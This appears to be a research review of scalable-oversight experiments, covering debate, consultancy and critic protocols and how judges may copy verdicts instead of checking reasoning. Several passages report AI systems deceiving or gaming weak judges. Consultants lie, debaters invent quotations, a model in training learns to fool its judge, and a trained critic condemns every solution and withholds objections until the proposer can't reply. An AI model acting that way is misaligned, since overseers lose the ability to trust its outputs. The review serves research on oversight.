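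Most experiments compare debate with assigned consultancy, in which the consultant sometimes has to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who tends to agree with the consultant will then be misled. Debate avoids this problem because someone always argues for the right answer, so part of the gap between the two methods comes from the design. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a win for debate in this comparison shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues also call assigned consultancy a weak baseline.

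Assigning sides is still useful because it keeps a judge who simply trusts the adviser from scoring well. But a comparison of debate with consultancy is weak evidence of how useful debate is unless the study also reports the judge's unaided score and the score from trusting an adviser who chooses which side to argue.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Two experiments in 2022 found that short debates between people did not help judges answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer, more flexible debates. They used questions about science fiction stories from a reading test called QuALITY. Each question had the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

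The 19 participants included 12 members of a university debating team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The study had no group of judges working alone, but in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges would therefore have scored close to 50% unaided, and most of the 34-point gain in debates must come from something in the transcripts.

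With GPT-4 in place of the human advisers, judges scored 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. Comparing honest and dishonest consultants helps to explain why debate lost its advantage. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell which side it was on. A more skilful liar would remove some of these clues, but others are real evidence about the answer, because an adviser who can't find a supporting passage may be defending something the story doesn't support.

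The researchers also classified the judges' mistakes and found that in 13% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had relied on superficial features of the debaters' behaviour. That figure doesn't show how often judges relied on such features and reached the right verdict. The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. The team introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over that period.

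Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used QuALITY questions with language models as the debaters. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Unlike the earlier study, this one measured how judges did alone:

| Accuracy | Judge alone | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
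|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Both kinds of judge scored 28 points higher with debate than when working alone, and these gains do not depend on the weak consultancy baseline. Debate also improved as the debaters became more persuasive, while consultancy got worse. Selecting for persuasive speeches helped consultants defending wrong answers more than it helped those defending right ones.

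Khan and colleagues found several signals that influenced the model judges. Longer speeches won more often, and some verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Judges sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Debaters assigned the wrong answer also often conceded, which revealed the correct answer to the judge.

The team limited the length of speeches, ran each debate in both orders for the model judges, and chose the most tempting wrong answers to reduce concessions. These steps block several shortcuts, but judges could still pick a winner by counting quotations. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones invented more quotations. Always picking the debater with more verified text would be a useful baseline.

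### Evidence and argument

A verified quotation is not answer leakage. Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back, and a debater quotes the line "We turned back because the fuel had leaked away." The line entails the answer, which the judge couldn't have known without help, but the judge only has to read it. A correct verdict then shows that debate can bring the decisive passage to the judge's attention, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that the judge can weigh competing arguments.

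Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies in which the advisers could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with both, and lowest with arguments alone. The researchers concluded that free-form arguments help whoever is defending the wrong answer, but they kept them in their main experiments because they are more natural for human judges and closer to real use.

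The quotation-only version is close to a masked condition and resembles the evidence-only assistant in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. In both, the judge did well with evidence alone, without commentary from the debaters or the assistant. The choice of quotations can still signal the answer, for example if one side offers only irrelevant passages, and Khan and colleagues ran this test only with a model as judge. Even so, the result suggests that the gain from debate came from the evidence and that the arguments reduced it.

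The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on the judge receiving verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. The same problem arises when a stronger model's advantage comes from reasoning that no source document contains.

### Debates with no hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models of different strength were the judges.

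When the judges could not read the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they could read it themselves.

On text questions without a hidden article, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
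| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

There was no significant difference on questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative cases, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. They conclude that debate brought little or no benefit on these questions.

Most of the advantage over working alone disappeared when the debaters had no private information, as we would expect if the advantage came from debaters passing evidence to the judges. It could also have disappeared because the judges' training probably included many direct questions and few debates, or because training in honesty made the debaters poor advocates for wrong answers. Debate still beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but the design of the consultancy baseline can explain at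 least part of that result.

### What rebuttal adds

Irving and colleagues originally argued for debate on the grounds that lying should be harder than refuting a lie, so a dishonest debater would lose to an opponent who exposes the false claims. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether rebuttal is what helps the judge.

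They trained a small Llama model to win debates against copies of itself, and another to persuade a judge as a lone consultant. Both could read the QuALITY stories, and the judge could not. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, because the standard version sided with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant's training. On 433 questions, they compared four arrangements:

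| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant with an assigned side | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, in separate sessions with the results combined | 72% |
| The same two consultants together, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat the single consultant by 9 points. Hearing a case for each answer accounts for 4 of those points, and reading the two cases together accounts for another 3. Neither adviser responds to the other in either arrangement, so rebuttal accounts for at most the remaining 2 points. Those may instead come from a difference in training, because the debate model had trained against an opponent and the consultant had not. Arnesen and colleagues also ran single-turn debates, in which no one could reply, and the judge was just as accurate.

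Judges in other experiments also did not need rebuttal to benefit from debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds. But all of these debaters were language models from 2024 or earlier, and they may have been poor at rebuttal. Michael and colleagues' judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Stronger debaters might make better use of rebuttal.

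Judge accuracy rose by 4 points over the course of debate training but showed no clear trend during consultancy training. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The consultant came to quote less, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debater's success transferred almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o, but the consultant's transferred poorly, which suggests that the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one particular model.

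### The dispute over open consultancy

Roger proposed open consultancy in 2024 as a stronger baseline for debate. As Recchia and colleagues describe the proposal, the adviser is trained to maximize the probability an evaluator assigns to its chosen side being correct. The argument for this baseline depends on that training.

Suppose a judge believes the best case for the right answer 80% of the time and the best case for the wrong answer 60% of the time. If the consultant is assigned each side half the time, the judge is right ½ × (0.8 + 0.4) = 60% of the time. A consultant who chooses a side and wants only to be believed will always pick the right answer, because the judge believes it more often. Anyone who accepts that choice is then right every time. On this view, the judge's verdicts matter during training, but afterwards the judge does better to trust the consultant than to evaluate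 each justification.

The main objection is that the truth may not have this advantage. If the judge found the wrong case more convincing, with the 80% and 60% reversed, the same adviser would always choose the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for persuasion narrowed the advantage of consultants who defended the right answer. A layperson might accept a plausible proof that √3 is irrational and, on another day, an equally plausible one that it is rational. A debate makes the judge compare the two and choose, which may expose a weakness the judge would miss in either proof alone.

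Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without the training. They reused only the consultancy transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. The judges therefore read some of the same transcripts, but a much larger share argued for the right answer. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images, so a judge who always agreed with it would get the same scores.

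An early version of this analysis mistakenly selected sides using the judge's answers instead of the consultant's. After this error was corrected, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant, so their judging added little to its choice.

The researchers compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices in open debate, but they also rejected more right ones. When judges couldn't see the article, they were more accurate overall in open consultancy, because the adviser was usually right.

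The better protocol depends on how the verdict will be used. If only the answer matters, the judge can copy a reliable adviser without harm. But if the verdict is the adviser's reward, a judge that approves wrong choices as readily as right ones reinforces the adviser's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues also avoid assigned sides by letting their critic agree with the proposed answer.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent protocol in which two consultants start out disagreeing about a hard science or general knowledge question. They look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either can adopt the other's answer. Judges scored 62.1% with this method and 49.2% with fixed-side debate.

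The paper's theory assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree, so this gain could come entirely from copying. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and disagree in 30%. A judge who accepts every agreed answer and tosses a coin for the rest would score 50% + 15% = 65% without following any argument. In a fixed-side debate, the same judge would score 50%.

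The researchers regard this as an advantage, because a weak judge has less to do. They also assume that the consultants are broadly honest. The result is useful if that assumption holds, but it is not evidence that judges can catch a dishonest consultant. Jiang, Chen and colleagues prove that when agreement is common, accuracy depends mainly on the consultants and only weakly on the judge. The natural baseline is therefore how often the consultants end up with the right answer.

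### Opinions recorded before and after

In some newer studies, judges answer the question before they hear any advice and again afterwards. Each session includes a question-only condition, and comparing the two answers shows which judges changed their minds.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, with advice from GPT-4o, which cited reference sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies with assigned sides.

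The consultancy result looks as if the advice had almost no effect. But Rahman and colleagues also published the results by whether the consultant was right, which makes it possible to calculate how often judges took the consultant's side:

| Consultancy sessions | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sides with a consultant who is right | 135 of 218 | 183 of 218 |
| Judge sides with a consultant who is wrong | 90 of 230 | 144 of 230 |
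| Discriminability (d′) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.01 | −0.66 |

Judges became much more willing to side with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong, and only slightly better at telling when it was right. The supporting explanations in the JUPE benchmark had the same effect on model judges. Because the consultant was right about half the time, the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. If the consultant had been right 85% of the time, judges who followed it at the same rates would have been about 77% accurate.

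In a debate, a general willingness to agree favours neither side, so the rise of 6.9 points is better evidence that debate helped. Among people with mainstream views, debate sessions also ended less often in a switch from the right answer to the wrong one (8.6%, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions). The experiment can't show whether the cited sources, the arguments or the debaters' manner made the difference.

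*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

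These figures exaggerate the difference between the two protocols, because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The final scores differ by 9 points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a 9-point difference could be due to chance.

Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim that the debate had not covered, so they could not copy the debated answer directly. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. Even a score clearly above chance could have come from a shortcut. Debaters had to keep to one overall position on each topic, so a judge could have adopted the more impressive debater's position and worked out the related answer from it.

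Debate had mixed effects on model judges. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be due to chance. Copying a single stated answer can't explain Gemma's fall, since every transcript contained both answers. Arguments or signals in the transcripts must have misled Gemma on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

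In another test, the researchers instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false belief. After a consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. Overall accuracy fell only from 51.5% to 48% because the two changes partly offset each other, as they did with the human judges in the COVID-19 study. After a debate, the judge moved slightly further towards its initial belief in both cases.

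### Scoring the advantage of honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. In their example protocol, OpenTrust, the adviser picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school arithmetic questions, so OpenTrust would beat most protocols on this measure while providing no oversight.

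Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much better an adviser does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an adviser argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, ASD is 0.29. If the judge believes every adviser, both probabilities are 1 and ASD is zero, so restating an answer does not by itself raise ASD.

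The published results use a variant based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). It is a rescaling of the average probability that the judge gives the right answer when each side gets an equal chance to argue. That average is ½ + ASD/4, which makes the scores easier to read:

| Protocol | ASD | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
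| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 3 to 5 points higher with debate than alone. It scored much lower with consultancy, although a single argument did no harm. The researchers suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The consultants also had a different prompt, in which their sole goal was to convince the judge, so the questioning may not be the only cause.

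ASD protects against restating but not against signalling. If models write less fluently when they defend a false answer, a judge who notices only the fluency will produce a high score. The researchers reduced this risk by having the model that wrote the false solutions remove stylistic features that might give them away. The score also depends on how well current models can imitate a dishonest adviser. The experiment covered only 100 arithmetic questions.

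Training provides another test, because a model can learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares two ways of training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics with a weaker judge. The baseline rewarded the model according to the judge's verdict on its solution, and the model soon learned to fool the judge. When a critic argued against the solution, the judge stayed reliable, and the trained model reached a higher peak accuracy, recovering 45% of the performance gap. The researchers measured success by the correctness of final answers, so a judge that copies the critic can't inflate the result directly. They warn that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

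### How exposed each result is

The grades below are the ones used for monitors, and each applies only to the result named in that row.

| Result | Exposure to leakage | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debate 84%, consultancy 74% | Partly protected | Judges who see only the quotations |
| Khan and colleagues: debate adds 28 points to the judge's score alone | Partly protected | Human judges who see only the quotations, and a rule that counts verified text |
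| Kenton and colleagues: debate helps when an article is hidden | Partly protected | Judges who see only the quotations |
| Kenton and colleagues: little or no benefit without a hidden article | Partly protected | Speeches rewritten in one neutral style, in case signals hid a benefit |
| Kenton and colleagues: accuracy in open consultancy | Exposed | Judges who see only the consultant's choice |
| Arnesen and colleagues: debate 77%, one consultant 68% | Partly protected | The same debates with the rebuttals removed |
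| Jiang, Chen and colleagues: 62.1% when consultants can change sides | Exposed | Judges who see only the consultants' final answers |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate raises accuracy by 6.9 points | Partly protected | Judges who see only the cited sources |
| Carro and colleagues: debate raises human accuracy by 16.3 points | Partly protected | People who answer twice with no debate in between, and speeches in one neutral style |
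| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues: debate gives honesty a larger advantage | Partly protected | Arguments for both sides rewritten in one neutral style |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*: more correct answers after training | Protected | A critic that gives only a verdict, to show whether its arguments matter |

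## Whether a critique helps by the fault it finds or the verdict it gives

A critic who is free to agree or disagree with a proposed solution reveals what it believes by its verdict, and a judge can copy that verdict without reading the reasons. When the experimenter assigns the sides in a debate, the judge can't infer anything from which side a debater argues.

### What a bare verdict is worth

Suppose a judge working alone correctly marks 65 of 100 solutions as right or wrong. A critic then writes "agree" or "disagree" for each solution, followed by a page of reasons, and 80 of its verdicts are right. A judge who copies every verdict scores 80, a gain of 15, and would do so even if the reasons had nothing to do with the solutions.

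The reasons help only if they let the judge tell the critic's right verdicts from its wrong ones. If the judge accepts 76 of the 80 right verdicts and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, it scores 86, which is 6 more than it would get by copying every verdict. If it accepts only 70 of the right ones and still overrules 10 wrong ones, it scores 80, the same as copying, even though it disagreed with the critic 20 times. A score close to the critic's own could therefore come from pure copying or from a good deal of checking that didn't improve accuracy.

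Early research on critiques instead measured success by whether people found flaws. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. A reviewer who has to name a flaw can't copy it from a verdict of "disagree", but can copy it from the critique, even if the critic invented it. Simply warning reviewers that there is a flaw might also help, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. Measuring what the critique adds would require a comparison group that sees only the warning.

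### Critics for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested a proposer, a critic and a judge on 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and has to produce the next grid exactly. The critic was another copy of the proposer, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The judge always saw the problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden document to quote.

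The baseline was open consultancy, in which only the proposer spoke. In the debates, the critic first gave its verdict and reasons, and then both sides made two rounds of speeches.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 measures how well a judge handles one class of items, such as the wrong solutions:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 for wrong solutions is calculated from the judge's hits (wrong solutions it rejects), false alarms (right solutions it rejects) and misses (wrong solutions it accepts). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for right solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

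Under the main prompts, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points over consultancy for both the Gemini pair and the larger Qwen pair, and by 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. It made no reliable difference for the gpt-oss pair (+1.4) or the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2), though the experiment could easily have missed effects smaller than 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer incorrect solutions than in consultancy and rejected hardly any more correct ones.

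For the larger Qwen pair, part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from a poor baseline. The main prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example themselves. When the researchers removed those instructions, the judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They didn't repeat this test on the puzzles.

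Rebuttals added very little. On the three pairs that gained, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the whole debate. The useful part was therefore in the opening, which contains both the critic's verdict and its reasons.

Elasky and colleagues argue that for a pair to gain, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. On their account, both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and neither held for the other two.

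### What copying the critic would score

We would also expect the first condition if judges copied the critic's verdict, since a judge improves by copying a better classifier but not by copying an equal one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an online account rewritten in June, gives the judges' scores in each format. For comparison, the last column below gives the macro-F1 of a judge who always repeats the critic's verdict, calculated from the paper's counts of the critics' right and wrong verdicts.

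| Macro-F1 | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Copying the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Opus, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Larger Qwen, programs | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss, programs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Smaller Qwen, programs | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For the three pairs that gained, copying the critic's verdict would have produced nearly all of the improvement. The judges did slightly better than their critics on the puzzles and slightly worse on the programs. On the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash made 10 mistakes in 120 verdicts and its critic made 11, while Opus 4.5 made 23 in 119 and its critic made 26.

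Similar totals are not evidence that reading the critic's reasons helped the judge more than knowing its verdict alone would have. They also don't prove that the judge and critic made the same mistakes, because a judge could overrule the critic many times and be wrong as often as right.

By contrast, the judge in the gpt-oss pair scored 0.79 when it could see the debate, 6 points above its critic, so it can't have been copying the critic consistently. Yet Elasky and colleagues describe it as one of two judges that take the critic's word as testimony.

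### Signs of real checking

The evidence for the second condition comes from a transcript review in which Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input. The judges that gained from debate had done their own work in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate also fell.

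These figures show that a critic can discourage a weak judge from checking, but they are much weaker evidence that checking produced the gains. The larger Qwen judge checked its work in 99% of the consultancy verdicts reviewed and 98% of the debate verdicts, so it can't have improved by checking more often. The critic gave it either better things to check or a better verdict to copy.

Written working is also an unreliable sign of checking, because a judge can choose a verdict first and justify it afterwards. In most cases where judges wrongly rejected a correct solution, the reviewer found that they had built an argument for the mistake, though no person checked the reviewer's labels.

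The paper prints three debates in full. In all three the judge goes against the critic's verdict, which pure copying can't produce.

In the first case, a program has to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejects only totals below *n*. The critic accepted the program, but the judge tested it with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that it returned a tree with a total of 5, and correctly rejected it.

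According to the paper's summary of this debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. In the transcript, the critic worked out the minimum in its reasoning before one of its speeches and saw that the program might fail. It kept defending the program because it had been instructed not to change position. It is unclear whether the judge could read that reasoning, but the judge did its own calculation and reached the opposite verdict.

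The second case is the best evidence that the content of a critique can help, because the critic found a real fault but gave the wrong verdict. It noticed that the predicted grid for a puzzle contained a second copy of the input in the bottom right corner, but decided it couldn't prove this was a mistake and agreed with the solution. The judge went back to this objection, observed that the input appears exactly once in every example, and correctly rejected the grid. In the consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge had accepted the proposer's answer.

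In the third debate, the critic was right to reject the program but gave false reasons. The program printed four times the next power of two, which matched the sample answers but failed on the hidden tests. The critic objected to a different formula, four times the input. The judge saw that the program contained no such formula, so it dismissed the objection and accepted the program. Copying the critic's verdict would have given the judge the right answer.

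The judge in this example was right to dismiss the counterexample at *n* = 0, because the program in the full transcript handles that input correctly. Elasky and colleagues instead present the case as a judge ignoring a valid counterexample. The judge erred by testing larger inputs against the proposer's own formula, which the program was bound to match.

The three debates show that these judges sometimes check a critic's reasons, and that checking can hurt when the critic's verdict is right but its reasons are wrong. Because the debates were picked as illustrations, they can't show how often this happens.

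### The missing condition

None of the experiments showed the judge only "agree" or "disagree". The claim that debate gave these judges better labels doesn't need that condition, and neither does the finding that rebuttals added little. Three other conclusions do need it:

- that the critic's reasons, and not just its verdict, improved the judge
- that a judge has to check the critic's claims in order to benefit
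- that developers should train critics to write objections a judge can test, as the paper recommends

If the Gemini judge scored 0.90 when given only the critic's verdict, developers could skip the written critique and use the critic as the grader. If it scored 0.75, most of the gain would depend on the critic's reasons. The published gains may come partly from the leaked verdict, so they don't by themselves show how much the reasons help.

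The gpt-oss experiments may include such a condition by accident. In the one gpt-oss debate printed in full, the critic's opening is just the decision "DISAGREE". If its other openings were as short, the judges who saw only the opening saw a bare verdict. Their macro-F1 was 1.6 points lower than with no critic, a difference that could be due to chance. But this critic was no better than the judge, so a judge would gain little by copying its verdicts.

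### The June update

In the original paper, Elasky and colleagues left out mathematics problems graded by their final answer. In trial runs, a critic had approved a solution with a correct answer without checking the step that the rest of the solution depended on. Under this grading, a critic who finds a real gap in the argument can even lower the judge's score, because a solution with a gap still counts as correct if its final answer is correct.

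The June update adds three sets of such problems anyway. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair, 0.69 to 0.54, and for the gpt-oss pair, 0.75 to 0.68, but made no reliable difference for the smaller Qwen pair. The comparison with consultancy overstates debate's benefit, because the proposer's defence lowered all three judges' scores. Judges who saw only the solution scored 0.64 in the larger Qwen pair and 0.75 in the gpt-oss pair, so debate improved on the unaided score by about 5 points in the first pair and not at all in the second.

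The update also changes the explanation. The paper had credited judges with verifying what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues now write that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping" and that much of the gain probably comes from the critic's greater skill at classifying solutions. Their evidence is the judge's recall, the share of a class that it labels correctly, when the critic is right and when it is wrong:

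| Judge's recall | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Larger Qwen | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.78 | 0.52 |

A judge who only copied the critic's verdict would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. These judges' scores are far from that, so "just rubber stamping" is too strong. The gap between the columns doesn't measure copying, because the solutions that fool a critic are probably harder, and a judge working alone would also do worse on them. Measuring the judges' recall on the same two groups of solutions without a critic would show how much of the gap the critic caused. In every pair, the judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

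A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. The researchers responded by reporting balanced accuracy, which was 13 to 14 points higher than under consultancy on the three original pairs and about 6 points higher on the two new ones. This answers the objection, but a judge can also gain balanced accuracy by copying a good critic. The same reader said that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", which would be a fair description if the judge only passed on the critic's grade.

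### Objections with no fault behind them

A critic's verdict is informative only if the critic is free to agree and has a reason to be accurate. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* trained a critic by rewarding it for getting solutions rejected. Qwen3-30B was both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, such as "not sufficient as a proof", whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version of the game, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then criticize it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With a stronger judge, this increase was slower and smaller.

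A critic who objects to every solution gives no information about any particular one, so these judges were responding to the tone and the verdict itself. In the opening example, a judge who copied a critic that always disagreed would get a score equal to the number of wrong solutions. The proposer's accuracy still rose during training, and with the weaker judge it rose more than in consultancy. Better solutions at the end of training therefore don't prove that the critiques were sound or that the judge could evaluate them. The results come from a single run of each version.

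### Extra computation

A critic also adds computation, because a strong model examines the solution a second time and the judge benefits from that work. Letting the judge examine the solution twice might achieve some of the gain with less computation.

Total length doesn't explain the advantage over consultancy. On the puzzles, the Gemini pair scored 0.90 when the judge saw only the critic's opening and 0.77 in consultancy, even though consultancy used more tokens per task (about 59,000, compared with 43,000). On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried two independent consultants instead of one. This made no reliable difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

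But a consultant uses its tokens to defend a solution, while a critic tests it. A fairer comparison would give the judge the critic's tokens to check the solution a second time. One of the paper's experiments comes close by replacing the larger Qwen pair's judge with the model that had served as critic. The new judge scored 0.80 from the solution alone, compared with 0.66 for the original judge, and the critic's opening then added 4.6 points instead of 18.5. Three quarters of the benefit had come from the critic being a better model than the judge. The rest could come from the critic's reasons, from a second look at the solution, or from differences between the two prompts.

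Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* controls for length in another way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each of 28 questions, and a weaker model scored them with or without a critique. The paper measures how often the top-scoring solutions were right. For comparison, Sonnet also answered after thinking for as long as the longest debate. Debate did better than extra thinking on programming problems and on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, but worse on formal proofs in Lean.

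This control rules out one use of the extra tokens, writing better solutions. The judge got no extra time to check the solutions and never saw a critic's verdict without the critique, so the experiment doesn't show why critiques helped it choose.

Arcadia Alignment also reports that a critic's reasons can make a judge less likely to trust its correct verdict. The researchers turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money, and the critic often named several flaws and retracted them before finding a real one. By then the judge trusted the critic less, and might have done better if it had seen only the verdict "disagree".

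### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

Another way to evaluate a critique is to ignore the judge's verdict and check whether the critique leads to a better answer. A model reads its own solution and the critique, then writes a revised solution, and the critique gets credit if the revision is right. This test also has leaks, though it looks stricter because agreeing with the critic is no longer enough.

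Take the baker's faulty chain, "6 × 12 = 82. 82 − 47 = 35." Three critiques could all lead to the right answer, 25:

| Critique | What the reviser has to do |
|---|---|
| "6 × 12 is not 82." | Redo the multiplication and the subtraction |
| "The answer should be 25." | Copy the number |
| "This is wrong." | Try again from the start |

Only the first critique identifies the fault, but all three get the same score. The second is the most reliable, so training on this score encourages a critic to solve the problem itself and write the result into its critique. The score then measures how well the critic solves problems. A reviser can also copy a wrong number, just as a judge can copy a wrong verdict.

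Deleting the final answer from the critique removes only part of this help. "6 × 12 is 72" doesn't state the answer, 25, but it leaves the reviser only one subtraction to do. Whether that counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the test. The help is legitimate if the aim is a correct solution, but a correct revision is then only weak evidence that the reviser understood the mistake.

The third critique helps by prompting a second attempt. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and a fresh attempt succeeds on a quarter of the other 40. A critic who flags exactly those 40 raises the score to 70 without identifying a single fault. The verdicts still matter, because they keep the 60 right solutions from being revised. If a question has only two possible answers, flagging "yes" as wrong also reveals that the answer is "no", so the flag gives the solver the same answer as a full correction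 would.

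## Designing a study that rules leakage out

A researcher who plans for leakage before collecting data needs only a few extra experimental conditions. The choice of conditions depends on what the study is meant to show, so the first step is to state the claim.

### State the claim

| Claim about the justification | Compare the judge's score with | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| It leads to better decisions | The judge alone, and a rule that copies the adviser | The judge does as well alone, or copying does better |
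| It helps the judge check reasoning | The judge with the bare conclusion | The argument adds nothing to the conclusion |
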